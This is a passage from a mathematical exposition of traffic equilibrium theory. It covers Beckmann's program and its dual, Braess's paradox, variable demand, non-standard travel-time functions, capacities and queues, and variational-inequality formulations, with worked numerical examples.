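The derivative of V with respect to demand is the trip time, which explains why opening the link must lengthen trips at some demands. The link cannot raise V at any demand, and at zero demand V is zero with or without it. At low demand the link shortens trips, so V grows more slowly with the link open, and by a demand of 2.58 it is about 52 lower than with the link closed. Above 8.89 the link is empty and V is the same in both cases. Somewhere between these two demands, V must therefore grow faster with the link open, which means trips take longer.

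At Braess's demand of 6, V is still 13 lower with the link open, but trips take nine minutes longer. The argument works for any new link in a network with one origin and one destination. If the link shortens trips at some demand and carries no traffic at some higher demand, it must lengthen trips at some demand in between.

With several demands, the partial derivative of V with respect to each demand is the trip time for that demand. Wang and colleagues prove this assuming only that travel times are nondecreasing. Extra demand for one trip never reduces that trip's time, a result Cominetti and colleagues credit to Hall in 1978. It can reduce the time of another trip, which they credit to Fisk in 1979.

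In the three-town example from the first section, the A–B trip takes 6 minutes at equilibrium and the B–C trip takes 9. If another 100 drivers an hour travel from B to C, some of the drivers going from A to C through B switch to the direct road. This reduces traffic from A to B and shortens that trip to 5.6 minutes. Adding 100 drivers an hour to the A–B demand instead shortens the B–C trip by the same 0.4 minutes. The two effects are equal because both are the mixed second derivative of V, and the order of differentiation makes no difference.

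### The dual program

The equilibrium link times also solve an optimisation problem of their own, known as the dual of Beckmann's program. It starts from a guess at the time τₐ on each link. Let Gₐ(τₐ) be the area between the link's travel-time curve and the vertical axis, from the height tₐ(0) up to τₐ. For any flow f and any guess at or above tₐ(0),

Φₐ(f) + Gₐ(τₐ) ≥ τₐ · f.

The right-hand side is the area of a rectangle of width f and height τₐ. The regions under and beside the curve together cover this rectangle, and their total area equals the rectangle's exactly when τₐ = tₐ(f).

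Add up these inequalities over all links. At the guessed times, each driver needs at least the shortest trip time, which we can call m(τ). For a single demand, then,

Φ ≥ d · m(τ) − Σₐ Gₐ(τₐ).

So every choice of link times gives a lower bound on Φ, and the dual program maximizes this bound. At the equilibrium times every inequality becomes an equation, so the highest bound equals the minimum of Φ.

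For a linear travel time αx + β, Gₐ(τₐ) is (τₐ − β)²/(2α). At the equilibrium times in Braess's network, Gₐ is 80 for each narrow street, 2 for each highway and 2 for the middle link, which sum to 166 over the five links. The bound is therefore 6 · 92 − 166 = 386, which equals the minimum of Φ.

When a flow is not an equilibrium, its Φ is larger than the lower bound on the minimum of Φ computed from its link times. With the link open and everyone still on the outer routes, Φ is 399 and the bound is 321. The difference, 78 = 6 · 13, is the total time drivers would save if each could switch to the quickest route without slowing it.

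According to Cominetti and colleagues, Fukushima proved in 1984 that the equilibrium link times are the dual's only solution. This gives a second proof that link times are unique. If a link's time is continuous in its flow, a longer time requires a greater flow, so Gₐ is strictly convex even if the travel-time function has flat stretches.

A road whose time is β at every flow needs separate treatment, because its curve never rises above β. In *Single-level reformulations for network pricing under Wardrop equilibrium with separable affine costs*, Miguel Anjos and José Neto include such roads by requiring τₐ ≤ β. They use the dual to choose tolls that maximise revenue. A toll-setter has to anticipate how drivers will respond, which puts one optimisation problem inside another. Requiring Φ to equal its dual bound ensures that the flows are an equilibrium, so only a single problem remains.

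### From the Kuhn–Tucker conditions to the 1956 book

Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's study of drivers' route choices grew out of a project with other aims. *Insights into the Why, How and When of the Traffic Network Equilibrium* (Boyce, 2005) reconstructs its history from discussion papers and letters. The project began in 1951 at the Cowles Commission, a centre for mathematical economics at the University of Chicago, with funding from the RAND Corporation, which was mainly interested in the capacity of railways. In a 1954 letter, McGuire wrote that the team had originally hoped to advise on dispersing cities for defence.

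The project's leader, Tjalling Koopmans, had developed a model for shipping goods at the lowest cost, but it did not include congestion. Beckmann and McGuire added congestion in August 1952. They used Kuhn and Tucker's 1951 conditions to find the flows that minimise total transport cost, and found that marginal costs must be equal on all routes in use and that tolls could bring this about. They had thus worked out the system optimum well before they had a program for the equilibrium. Their paper described the goods that each node sends out or takes in, but did not mention demand between particular origins and destinations.

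By late 1953 Beckmann and McGuire had written a verbal account of how drivers behave, which includes Wardrop's condition and calls for an equilibrium model. *Traffic Quarterly* rejected it. Boyce judges from an abstract of December 1953 that Beckmann understood the equilibrium problem but had not yet found the convex program. On May 19, 1954, Koopmans asked the economist William Vickrey to appraise a complete manuscript. Beckmann therefore seems to have found the program in the five months between, a period for which Boyce's chronology lists no documents.

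In hindsight, getting from the optimum to the equilibrium only required minimizing the sum of the areas under the travel-time curves instead of total time. Beckmann and colleagues introduced this sum to prove that an equilibrium exists and, according to Boyce, did not interpret it.

RAND issued the study as a memorandum in May 1955, and Yale University Press published it as a book at the end of that December, dated 1956. Boyce counts nine reviews, none of which recognised the importance of the convex program.

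N. O. Jorgensen rediscovered Beckmann's convex program in a 1963 master's thesis at Berkeley, and Braess did so in the paper that contains his paradox. Nagurney and Boyce (2005), in *Preface to "On a Paradox of Traffic Planning"*, report that when Braess wrote his paper he knew neither Wardrop's paper nor the book by Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten. Jorgensen and Braess both took demand as fixed, whereas the book lets it vary.

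### Demand that varies with travel time

If a trip takes longer, fewer people make it. Let Wₖ(d) be the longest trip time at which d people would still make trip k. Wₖ falls as d rises, because the most eager travellers go first. The program with variable demand is to minimise

Σₐ Φₐ(fₐ) − Σₖ ∫₀ᵈ Wₖ(w) dw,

where the upper limit d of each integral is dₖ, and the demands are now variables as well as the flows.

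The second sum is the new term. A small group of ε extra travellers adds ε · mₖ to the first sum and ε · Wₖ(dₖ) to the second. At a minimum, neither adding nor removing travellers can lower the objective. If anyone travels, the trip must therefore take exactly as long as the least eager traveller will tolerate, so mₖ = Wₖ(dₖ). If nobody travels, mₖ is at least Wₖ(0). Wardrop's condition holds as before among those who travel.

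The existence and uniqueness proofs carry over to variable demand if we treat staying at home as a road. Suppose at most M people would ever make the trip, and add a road from its origin to its destination for the people who stay at home. When e people use this road, it takes time Wₖ(M − e), which rises with e. The demand is now fixed at M because everyone travels on some road, and the area under the new road's curve equals the extra term plus a constant. If link times strictly increase and Wₖ strictly falls, both the link flows and the demands are unique. Beckmann and colleagues proved this result directly, without the extra road.

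Levinson (2026), in *Braess's Paradox Implies Reduced Demand*, gives Braess's network a variable demand with W(d) = 180 − 30d, so 6 thousand people an hour would travel if the trip took no time. The stay-at-home road, which carries the e = 6 − d thousand who don't travel, takes 30e minutes. With the middle link closed, the trip takes 50 + 5.5d minutes. This equals 180 − 30d at a demand of 3.66, which gives a trip of 70.14 minutes. With the link open, everyone takes the middle route, which needs 10 + 21d minutes, and the demand is 3.33 with a trip of 80 minutes. Opening the link therefore makes the trip about ten minutes longer and leads 9 per cent of travellers to give up, whereas planners usually expect a new road to attract traffic.

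Levinson repeated the calculation for 143 versions of W, with intercepts between 90 and 270 and slopes between 15 and 45. Opening the link lengthened the trip and reduced demand for 97 of them.

This count follows from the trip times for fixed demand. At any demand between 2.58 and 8.89, the trip takes longer with the link open than with it closed. A falling demand curve that crosses the closed-link trip time in this range must therefore cross the open-link trip time at a longer time and a lower demand. In 97 of the combinations, the demand curve crosses the closed-link trip time in this range.

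In the remaining 46, Levinson reports that demand rises when the link opens. This is correct for the 42 where demand with the link closed is below 2.58. In the other four, demand with the link closed is already above 8.89, so at the exact equilibrium the new link stays empty and opening it changes nothing.

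## Roads with flat, falling, jumping or capped travel times

The proofs for Beckmann's program assume that travel times are continuous in flow to show that an equilibrium exists, that they never fall as flow rises to show that equilibria match the minimisers of Φ, and that they strictly rise to show that link flows are unique. Real roads can violate all three assumptions. A quiet motorway takes as long with 400 vehicles an hour as with 200, a toll can double at a threshold, and a tunnel can reach capacity. Networks with a few roads are enough to show which results still hold in each case.

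### Many route flows behind one set of link flows

Route flows can vary even when every assumption holds, as in the earlier example of two parallel roads followed by two more. Suppose each road takes x hours at flow x and the demand is 1, so that each road carries 1/2 at equilibrium. If a flow s takes the upper road both times, then 1/2 − s takes the upper road and then the lower, 1/2 − s takes the lower and then the upper, and s takes the lower road both times. Every s from 0 to 1/2 gives the same link flows, and therefore an equilibrium with Φ = 1/2.

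This freedom grows quickly with the size of the network. A chain of ten such pairs has 1,024 routes. The total demand and the flows in the ten pairs give 11 equations for the route flows, so the equilibria form a 1,013-dimensional family.

Forecasts that add up over links, such as total travel time or the traffic on one street, are the same for the whole family, but forecasts about combinations of links can differ. For example, the share of drivers who use both upper roads can be anything from none to half. If drivers chose their second road independently of their first, s would be 1/4, but Wardrop's condition does not imply that they do.

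Fujishige, Goemans and colleagues (2017), in *Matroids are Immune to Braess Paradox*, study games in which each player picks a set of resources, which could be data centres instead of roads. They note that the equilibrium load on each resource is unique when costs strictly increase with load, although many different assignments of players to sets can produce it.

### Flat times

Now suppose two parallel roads each take an hour at any flow, and the demand is 1. If x is the flow on the first road, then Φ = x + (1 − x) = 1 for every x from 0 to 1, so every split is an equilibrium. Link flows are no longer unique, but link times are, as proved earlier for nondecreasing times.

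A toll collector needs to know the flows as well as the travel times. Suppose road A always takes half an hour, road B is free and always takes an hour, and the owner of A charges a toll worth p hours. Everyone takes A if p is below 1/2, and nobody does if p is above 1/2. At p = 1/2 the drivers are indifferent, so any share s of them can take A in equilibrium. The owner then collects s/2 hours per driver, and the average driving time is 1 − s/2 hours. These add up to 1 for every s because, by the theorem, time plus toll is the same in every equilibrium, but the split between driving time and revenue depends on s.

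Whether a best toll exists therefore depends on what indifferent drivers do. If they all choose A, the best toll is 1/2 and earns 1/2. If some choose B, there is no best toll, because the owner can get as close to 1/2 in revenue as they like by charging slightly less, but can never earn 1/2. In *Single-level reformulations for network pricing under Wardrop equilibrium with separable affine costs*, Anjos and Neto make the optimistic assumption that, among the equilibria for a given set of tolls, the one best for the toll-setter occurs. This is harmless in the two-road example, since a slightly lower toll would attract everyone to A.

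They also show that if every trip has a toll-free route, there is a limit above which raising a toll is pointless. Here that limit is 1/2, because of road B. If A's time rose even slightly with its traffic, the flow on A would be unique at each toll and the ambiguity would vanish.

### Falling times

Some services get quicker as more people use them. A bus company may run more buses when it has more passengers, which shortens the wait at the stop. Suppose two such services connect the same places, each takes 2 − x hours when its flow is x, and the total demand is 1.

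| Flow on service 1 | Time on service 1 | Time on service 2 | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.50 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.50 |

All three rows are equilibria. When everyone uses one service, the empty one takes twice as long, and when the travellers split evenly, the times are equal. The slope of Φ is 1 − 2x, which is positive at x = 0, zero at x = 1/2 and negative at x = 1, so all three points satisfy the first-order conditions. But Φ is no longer convex, and the middle equilibrium is its maximum, so minimising Φ finds only the other two.

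When travel times are continuous, the equilibria are exactly the flows that satisfy the first-order conditions, even if some times fall as traffic grows, because the derivation of those conditions did not assume rising times. An equilibrium still exists because Φ is continuous and has a minimum. However, the proof that every equilibrium minimizes Φ no longer works, because it compared the area under a curve with a rectangle and needed a curve that never falls. Even the equilibrium travel times are no longer unique, since the trip takes 1 hour in two of the equilibria and 1.5 hours in the third. Correa and Stier-Moses add that Φ may have several local minima when times can fall, so a descent method may stop at any of them.

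The middle equilibrium is unstable. If a few travellers move to service 1, it becomes quicker and others follow, until everyone uses it.

Even the equilibrium that minimises Φ need not be the best one. Suppose a road that always takes 1.4 hours replaces service 2. One equilibrium has everyone on the bus, with a 1-hour trip and Φ = 1.5. Another has everyone on the road, with a 1.4-hour trip and Φ = 1.4. Minimising Φ therefore selects the equilibrium in which every trip takes 24 minutes longer. The remaining equilibrium, at x = 0.6, is a tipping point. If fewer than 60 per cent of travellers take the bus, passengers switch to the road until the bus is empty.

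The equilibrium can be unique even when one travel time falls with flow. If the bus takes 2 − x at flow x and the road takes 1/2 + 2y at flow y, the slope of Φ is x − 1/2, which rises with x, so x = 1/2 is the only equilibrium. The equilibrium is unique whenever Φ is strictly convex over the feasible flows, and a road whose time rises steeply enough can keep Φ strictly convex even though the bus's time falls.

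### Jumping times

Suppose the demand is 1, road 1 takes one hour at flows up to 1/2 and three hours above that, and road 2 always takes two hours. If road 1 carries 1/2 or less, road 2 is in use but takes an hour longer than road 1. If road 1 carries more than 1/2, it is in use but takes an hour longer than road 2. So no flow satisfies Wardrop's condition.

The condition compares routes at their current times, but a driver who joins road 1 when its flow is exactly 1/2 will not get the current time. Bernstein and Smith (1994), in *Equilibria for Networks with Lower Semicontinuous Costs*, therefore use a definition of equilibrium that takes account of the change. In the form that Klimm and Warode (2018), in *Computing all Wardrop Equilibria parametrized by the Flow Demand*, give it, if hᵣ > 0, then for every route s that serves the same trip

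Tᵣ(h) ≤ lim inf Tₛ(h with ε moved from r to s), as ε falls to zero.

The right-hand side is the travel time on s just after a very small group switches to it. The lim inf is the smallest value that this time keeps coming arbitrarily close to as the group shrinks. If travel times are continuous, the group's effect on them shrinks to zero with its size, and the definition reduces to Wardrop's.

In the example, x = 1/2 is now an equilibrium. Drivers on road 2 need two hours and would need three if they switched, while drivers on road 1 need one hour and have no reason to move. It is the only equilibrium, because at any other flow a small group can still gain by switching. Half the drivers need twice as long as the other half, so travel times are no longer equal at equilibrium.

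Beckmann's program finds this flow without modification. The area under a jumping curve is still continuous, so Φ is 2 − x up to x = 1/2 and 1 + x beyond it. Its lowest point is the kink at 1/2, where the slope changes from −1 to 1. The first-order condition at a kink is that the slope is at most zero on the left and at least zero on the right. Here this means that road 2's two hours lie between road 1's one hour before the jump and three hours after it. Klimm and Warode prove the corresponding result for networks with one demand. Every node gets a time, as in Braess's analysis, and the difference between the times at a link's two ends must lie between the link's travel times just below and just above its current flow.

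Klimm and Warode give several reasons to allow jumps. A road may switch abruptly from free flow to congestion. Marginal travel times can also jump even when travel times are continuous. For example, if a road takes 1 hour up to a flow of 1/2 and 2x hours at any higher flow x, its travel time is continuous, but its marginal travel time jumps from 1 to 2 at x = 1/2. A system optimum is an equilibrium with respect to marginal travel times, so computing one requires handling such jumps.

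Whether an equilibrium exists can depend on the travel time exactly at the threshold. Suppose road 1 takes one hour at flows below 1/2 and three hours at flows of 1/2 or more. At x = 1/2 its drivers would now gain by moving to road 2, and at every other flow someone gains by switching, as before, so there is no equilibrium under either definition. Φ is unchanged, so its minimum is still at 1/2, but that flow is no longer an equilibrium. *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks* (Correa, Schulz and Stier Moses, 2003) reports a similar example from Florian and Hearn.

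Bernstein and Smith prove that equilibria exist under fairly general conditions when travel times are lower semicontinuous. For a nondecreasing travel time, this means that the function takes the lower of the two values at each jump. Some proposals for congestion charging, which motivated their work, used tolls that rise in steps. To be sure of an equilibrium, a planner should apply the higher rate only when traffic exceeds the threshold, not as soon as traffic reaches it.

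De Palma and Nesterov propose another definition, the normal equilibrium, in *Optimization formulations and static equilibrium in congested transportation networks*. It exists under very general assumptions. They use variational inequalities, which require that no other feasible flow has a smaller total time at the current travel times.

### Hard capacities and waiting times

In Pigou's example, road 1 takes x hours when its flow is x, and road 2 always takes one hour. Suppose road 1 can carry a flow of at most 1/2. When half the drivers use each road, the times are 1/2 and 1. Drivers on road 2 would save time by switching, but road 1 is full. A capacity is a jump in travel time from finite to infinite, so this flow is an equilibrium under the definition that counts the time after switching.

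In Beckmann's program the capacity is one more constraint, x ≤ 1/2, with its own multiplier μ. The first-order conditions become

x + μ = 1, μ ≥ 0, and μ(1/2 − x) = 0.

By the last equation, μ can be positive only when the road is full. Here x = 1/2 and μ = 1/2. In a larger network, Wardrop's condition holds when the multipliers of the full links along each route are added to that route's travel time. Correa and colleagues credit this observation to Hearn (1980).

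The multiplier can be a waiting time. If drivers queue for half an hour to enter road 1 and then need half an hour to drive along it, both roads take an hour. When the wait is shorter than half an hour, drivers arrive faster than the road admits them and the queue grows. When it is longer, they go to road 2 and the queue shrinks. If a flow of 1 means a thousand vehicles an hour, the queue settles at 250 vehicles.

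The multiplier can also be interpreted as a toll. The capacity happens to produce the system optimum for Pigou's roads, as a toll of 1/2 does. With a queue, drivers lose 1/4 in total by waiting, so everyone needs an hour and the optimal division of traffic saves no time. A toll turns the lost 1/4 into revenue. If the authorities hand out permits instead, drivers neither queue nor pay, and the permit holders keep the whole gain.

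Correa and Stier-Moses describe the queueing interpretation as controversial. One difficulty is that the program sets the wait to whatever makes the two roads equally attractive, without modelling how vehicles arrive and leave. Also, waiting times need not be unique. If road 2 also had a capacity of 1/2, both roads would be full, and the conditions would determine only the difference between the two waits. Drivers could wait half an hour on road 1 and not at all on road 2, or five and a half hours on road 1 and five hours on road 2.

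Modellers often replace capacities with a travel-time function that goes to infinity as flow nears the limit. Correa and colleagues report that Boyce, Janson and Eash found that such functions predict unrealistically long delays and roundabout routes. On Pigou's capped road, the time could be x + ε/(1/2 − x) for a small positive ε. As ε shrinks, the equilibrium flow approaches 1/2 and the extra term approaches 1/2, which is the multiplier. Correa and colleagues prove that the limiting flows always solve the capped program, but the total times need not approach the program's driving time. On the two roads, the total stays at 1 for every ε, while driving time in the capped program is 3/4, because the steep function includes waiting time, which the capped program counts only in the multiplier.

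### Several equilibria in capped networks

If nobody has to queue or pay for a place on a full road, capped networks can have equilibria that do not solve the program. Correa and colleagues call a flow an equilibrium if no route with spare room on every link is quicker than a route in use for the same trip. Equilibria under this definition can differ in total travel time.

Suppose two groups of drivers, each with a demand of 2, can use a bridge that always takes an hour and has a capacity of 2. Group 1 also has its own road, which always takes an hour. Group 2 has its own road too, which takes x hours at flow x. In one equilibrium, half of group 2 crosses the bridge and every trip takes an hour. In another, all of group 1 uses the bridge, since its drivers are indifferent between their two routes. The bridge is then full, so group 2 must take its own road, which takes two hours. Total travel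 time is 4 in the first equilibrium and 6 in the second, and other equilibria give every value in between.

The equilibria do not form a convex set. In one equilibrium, group 1 stays off the bridge and half of group 2 uses it, while in another, group 1 fills it. In the flow midway between them, the bridge has spare room and group 2's road takes an hour and a half, so drivers in group 2 would switch to the bridge.

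The gap can be as large as we like. Consider a version of Braess's network in which the two narrow streets take x hours at flow x and can carry a flow of at most 1/2, the two highways take an hour each, and the middle link takes no time. Add a direct road from A to D that always takes 10 hours, and let the demand be 1. If half the drivers take each outer route, every trip takes an hour and a half. The middle route would take only an hour, but no driver can switch to it because both narrow streets are full.

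Suppose a flow z takes the middle route. Each of these drivers occupies a place on both narrow streets, so an equal flow z has to take the direct road. The drivers on the direct road cannot switch, since every other route uses a full street. The total time is 1.5 + 8z, which reaches 5.5 when z = 1/2. If the direct road took longer than 10 hours, this total would be higher, but the total for the best equilibrium would stay at 1.5.

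No set of waiting times supports the bad equilibria. Any wait at the bridge would send group 1 back to its own road. In Braess's network, drivers accept the 10-hour road only if the wait at each narrow street is at least eight and a half hours. Drivers on the middle route would then wait twice, so they would leave it. Waiting times are the multipliers on the capacity constraints when these are added to Beckmann's program, so the flows that some set of waiting times supports are exactly the solutions of that program. In these examples, the solutions have total times of 4 and 1.5 respectively.

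Correa and colleagues prove that solutions of the capped program are as efficient, in the worst case, as equilibria without capacities. The 4/3 bound for linear travel times therefore also holds for these solutions. They find no bound for equilibria with capacities in general.

They also discuss an objection by Marcotte, Nguyen and Schoeb. Suppose a full tunnel leads to two roads, one quicker than the other. Under the definition above, drivers can stay on the slower road at equilibrium, because every route through the tunnel counts as full. But they could switch to the quicker road without taking up any more room in the tunnel. The rule that no small group can gain by switching excludes this case but still allows the equilibria at the bridge and in Braess's network, where switching would overload a road.

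### Nesterov and de Palma's model

Nesterov and de Palma, in *Stationary Dynamic Solutions in Congested Transportation Networks*, describe each link by only a free-flow time and a capacity, with no travel-time function. Below capacity, the link's travel time is its free-flow time. When the flow reaches capacity, a queue forms in front of the link, and the travel time can take any value above the free-flow time. Chudak, Dos Santos Eleuterio and Nesterov (2007), in *Static Traffic Assignment Problem*, compare this model with Beckmann's and note that a link's travel time is a variable of the optimisation problem and the flow on that link alone does not determine it.

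Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026), in *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, a survey of Nesterov's work, state three conditions for equilibrium. Writing t⁰ₐ for link a's free-flow time and cₐ for its capacity, they are:

- tₐ ≥ t⁰ₐ and fₐ ≤ cₐ on every link,
- (tₐ − t⁰ₐ)(cₐ − fₐ) = 0, so drivers wait only at full links,
- all traffic takes the quickest routes at the times tₐ, waiting included.

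These are the first-order conditions for minimising Σₐ t⁰ₐfₐ, the total time spent moving, subject to the capacities. The objective and constraints are linear, and the waiting times are again the multipliers.

The survey gives an example with three towns. The direct road from town 1 to town 3 takes 60 minutes, the road from 1 to 2 takes 15 and the road from 2 to 3 takes 30. Each road can carry 2,000 vehicles an hour. Every hour, 1,500 vehicles travel from 1 to 3 and another 1,500 from 2 to 3. The route from 1 to 3 through town 2 is quicker, so drivers choose it until 500 an hour do and the road from 2 to 3 is full. The route through town 2 must then take as long as the direct road, so the wait for the road from 2 to 3 is 60 − 45 = 15 minutes. Local drivers from town 2 join the same queue, so their trip takes 45 minutes instead of 30.

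Closing the road from 1 to 2 removes the queue. Drivers from town 1 still need 60 minutes and drivers from town 2 save 15, so this is Braess's paradox with two demands. Opening the road lowers the time spent moving from 2,250 to 2,125 vehicle-hours each hour but adds 500 vehicle-hours of queueing.

A toll worth 15 minutes on the road from 2 to 3 would remove the queue without changing any route flow. Gasnikov and colleagues prove this for any network in the model, and suggest finding the right toll by raising it gradually wherever queues appear. They caution that this assumes traffic can keep flowing at exactly the road's capacity without a queue.

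The model needs only quantities that engineers can measure, whereas the coefficient and exponent in the Bureau of Public Roads formula have to be fitted to data. It is also a limiting case of Beckmann's model. As the exponent grows to infinity, the delay below capacity vanishes and the travel-time curve becomes vertical at capacity.

Travel times are flat below capacity, so link flows are not always unique. Some modellers therefore add a strictly convex term to the objective to select one equilibrium. If demand exceeds capacity, there is no equilibrium. In the three towns, the wait stays at 15 minutes while local demand from town 2 grows from 1,500 to just under 2,000 vehicles an hour, because through drivers move to the direct road. At exactly 2,000, any wait of 15 minutes or more satisfies the conditions, and above 2,000 they have no solution. According to Gasnikov and colleagues, commercial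 software still relies mainly on smooth travel-time functions.

### Demand that never gets through

A queue can add to a route's travel time only until the road has no room for more vehicles. Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2024), in *Selfish routing on transportation networks with supply and demand constraints*, include this limit in a model where the travel time on a link depends on its density, the number of vehicles per kilometre. A link passes on less traffic if the next one is too crowded to accept it, so a queue spreads backwards from a bottleneck and may reach the origin.

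One of their examples has two separate routes and a demand of 1,500 vehicles an hour. Route 1 is 2.5 kilometres long and takes 3.75 minutes when empty, but its last half kilometre can carry only 1,000 vehicles an hour. Route 2 is 8 kilometres long, takes 12 minutes and can carry 1,500. Together the routes could carry all the traffic. But even when the queue on route 1 reaches back to the origin, that route takes only 11.25 minutes, so every driver chooses it and 500 vehicles an hour never enter the network.

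In the capped program, the multiplier for route 1 would be 8.25 minutes, the wait that makes both routes take 12 minutes. But the road before the bottleneck can hold only enough cars to cause a 7.5-minute delay. The rest of the queue forms at the origin, where drivers for both routes wait together, so it doesn't make route 2 any faster relative to route 1.

The problem disappears when the queue has more room. When Toso and colleagues lengthen each of route 1's three links to 1.5 kilometres, 1,000 vehicles an hour take route 1 and 500 take route 2, everyone gets through, and both routes take 12 minutes. The system optimum divides the drivers the same way but has no queue, and its total travel time is 17/24 of the equilibrium total.

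They prove that for separate routes an equilibrium always exists and the trip time is unique. They also find unserved demand in a network shaped like Braess's, where 900 vehicles an hour head for a road that can admit only 800. This result depends on drivers for all routes sharing one queue at the origin. They expect that if each route had its own queue, a long wait for the quickest route would persuade some drivers to take another.

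## Roads that delay each other

So far, the time on a link has depended only on that link's own traffic. This is wrong at a junction without signals, where drivers on the side road wait for gaps in the main road's traffic. It is also wrong on a two-lane country road, where a car behind a slow lorry can overtake only when the opposite lane is clear. The time in one direction therefore depends on the flow in the other, which the model treats as a separate link. Correa and Stier-Moses give an example from telecommunications, where traffic in one wireless cell interferes with nearby cells. According to Boyce and colleagues, William Prager emphasised as early as 1954 that the time on a link may depend on the flows on other links.

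Wardrop's condition stays the same when roads delay each other, because it only compares travel times, however those times are determined. Beckmann's potential is harder to extend because it adds up the areas under the links' travel-time curves, and a link whose travel time depends on several flows no longer has a single curve.

### When a potential still exists

Suppose two roads join the same places, the demand is 1, and the travel times in hours are

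t₁ = x₁ + a·x₂ and t₂ = x₂ + b·x₁,

where a and b are zero or positive. If a = 0 and b = 1/2, for example, road 2 gives way to road 1. At equilibrium two thirds of the drivers take road 1, and both roads take 2/3 of an hour.

Φ could be extended to such roads by filling the network gradually from empty up to the current flows and adding up the time on each driver's link at the moment they join it. When each link's time depends only on its own flow, this total is the usual sum of areas, whichever link fills first. On the two roads, the order matters. If road 1 fills first, its traffic delays everyone who then enters road 2, and the total is x₁²/2 + x₂²/2 + b·x₁x₂. If road 2 fills first, the last term is a·x₁x₂ instead. With a = 0 and b = 1/2, the total at the equilibrium flows is 0.39 if road 1 fills first and 0.28 if road 2 does, so Φ has no single value.

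For any network, take two links i and j and add a small flow ε to link i and a small flow δ to link j. If link i comes first, its extra traffic lengthens the time on j by ε·∂tⱼ/∂fᵢ for the δ drivers who follow. If link j comes first, it lengthens the time on i by δ·∂tᵢ/∂fⱼ for the ε drivers who follow. The two totals differ by

εδ(∂tⱼ/∂fᵢ − ∂tᵢ/∂fⱼ).

We can turn any order of filling into any other through many small swaps of this kind. The total therefore has a single value if, at all flows and for every pair of links,

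∂tᵢ/∂fⱼ = ∂tⱼ/∂fᵢ.

This is the symmetry condition, which for the two roads is a = b. When it holds, the slope of Φ with respect to a link's flow is still that link's travel time, and the first-order conditions are still Wardrop's. Boyce and colleagues credit this extension to Stella Dafermos's papers of 1971 and 1972.

Real roads seldom satisfy the symmetry condition. Boyles and colleagues point out that an extra car on a motorway delays the drivers waiting on a slip road far more than an extra car on the slip road delays the motorway. An extra lorry probably slows cars more than an extra car slows lorries.

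### Why fixed demand helps

The symmetry condition considers adding traffic to one link without removing it from anywhere else, which is impossible when demand is fixed. The economist William Sandholm, in *Large Population Potential Games* (2009), proved that symmetry is needed only for feasible changes, in which traffic shifts from one route to another. Two parallel roads allow only one kind of shift, so they always have a potential, whatever a and b are:

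Φ(x) = ∫₀ˣ [t₁(z, 1 − z) − t₂(z, 1 − z)] dz.

The potential's slope is the difference between the two travel times, as before. Milchtaich's *Potential in population games* (2026) also defines a potential by how it varies within the feasible set.

Fixed demand can also rescue a larger network. Boyles and colleagues put interactions into Braess's network at the two points where traffic merges. At D, the highway from B now takes 50 + x + y/2 minutes when it carries x and the narrow street from C carries y, and the narrow street takes 10y + 5x. An extra driver on the highway therefore delays the street ten times as much as an extra driver on the street delays the highway, so the condition fails. But all 6 thousand drivers an hour pass through D, so x + y = 6, and

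10y + 5x = 5.5y + x/2 + 27.

The right-hand side gives the same travel time at every feasible flow, and its cross-effect, 1/2, matches the highway's. The other merge, at C, is already symmetric, since the highway from A takes 50 + x + y/2 and the middle link takes 10 + y + x/2, where x is the highway's flow and y is the link's. A potential therefore exists. At its minimum, 3.39 thousand drivers an hour go through B only, 1.94 thousand go through C only, and 0.67 thousand take the middle route. Every trip takes 95.3 minutes, compared with 93.1 minutes when the middle link is closed. Braess's paradox therefore still occurs with the merges, but the link now adds about two minutes to each trip instead of nine.

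With three or more routes, however, a potential may not exist even for feasible changes, so we need a description of equilibrium that doesn't require one.

### The variational inequality

Smith (1979) gave such a description in *The existence, uniqueness and stability of traffic equilibria*, for towns where delays at junctions depend on the flow along intersecting links. The description follows from Wardrop's condition in two steps.

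The first step is familiar from the proof that every equilibrium minimises Φ. If we freeze the link times at their values at an equilibrium f, no other feasible flow g has a smaller total time, so

Σₐ tₐ(f)·gₐ ≥ Σₐ tₐ(f)·fₐ, or more briefly t(f)·(g − f) ≥ 0.

Suppose that f satisfies this inequality for every feasible g, but that some drivers take route r when route s is quicker for the same trip. Let g be the flow after a small group of drivers, of size ε, moves from r to s. At the frozen times, the total travel time of g is smaller than that of f by ε(Tᵣ − Tₛ), which contradicts the inequality. The Wardrop equilibria are therefore exactly the flows that satisfy the inequality for every feasible g.

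In *Traffic Equilibrium and Variational Inequalities*, Dafermos (1980) recognised Smith's formulation as a variational inequality, a type of problem that mathematicians had developed for partial differential equations in mechanics. If Φ exists, t(f)·(g − f) is its slope at f in the direction g − f, so the inequality is the first-order condition that this slope is non-negative for every feasible g. But the derivation does not use Φ or restrict how one link's flow affects another's time. The same inequality also covers several classes of traveller, and a version with marginal times describes fleets that split their traffic.

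Boyles and colleagues compare the traffic problem to an object in a frictionless container, where a force at each point pushes the object in some direction. The object stays still if the force is zero or presses the object against a wall so that it cannot slide. In the traffic problem, the container is the set of feasible flows, and the force at f points in the direction −t(f), towards smaller total time with travel times held at their current values.

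### Existence by Brouwer's theorem

Without Φ we cannot prove that an equilibrium exists by minimising a function, so we use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem instead. By this theorem, any continuous function from a convex, closed and bounded set to itself has a fixed point, meaning a point that the function maps to itself. In one dimension, the graph of a continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal.

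The feasible link flows form a convex, closed and bounded set. For each feasible flow f, let P(f) be the feasible flow closest to f − t(f). (Subtracting times from flows has no physical meaning, but only the direction of −t(f) matters.) Every point has exactly one closest point in a convex, closed set, and this closest point moves continuously as the original point moves. So if travel times are continuous, P is continuous, and Brouwer's theorem provides a flow f with P(f) = f.

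This f is an equilibrium. Take any feasible g and a number λ between 0 and 1. The flow f + λ(g − f) is feasible, so it is no closer to f − t(f) than f is. Squaring the two distances gives

|t(f) + λ(g − f)|² ≥ |t(f)|².

Expanding the left-hand side, cancelling |t(f)|² and dividing by λ leaves

2t(f)·(g − f) + λ|g − f|² ≥ 0.

As λ shrinks to zero, this becomes the variational inequality.

For two parallel roads, P maps the flow x on road 1 to x − (t₁ − t₂)/2, or to the nearer end of [0, 1] if that value lies outside the interval. With a = 0 and b = 1/2, the new flow is x/4 + 1/2, and the only fixed point is 2/3. With a = b = 2, the new flow is 2x − 1/2, cut off at 0 and 1, and the fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1.

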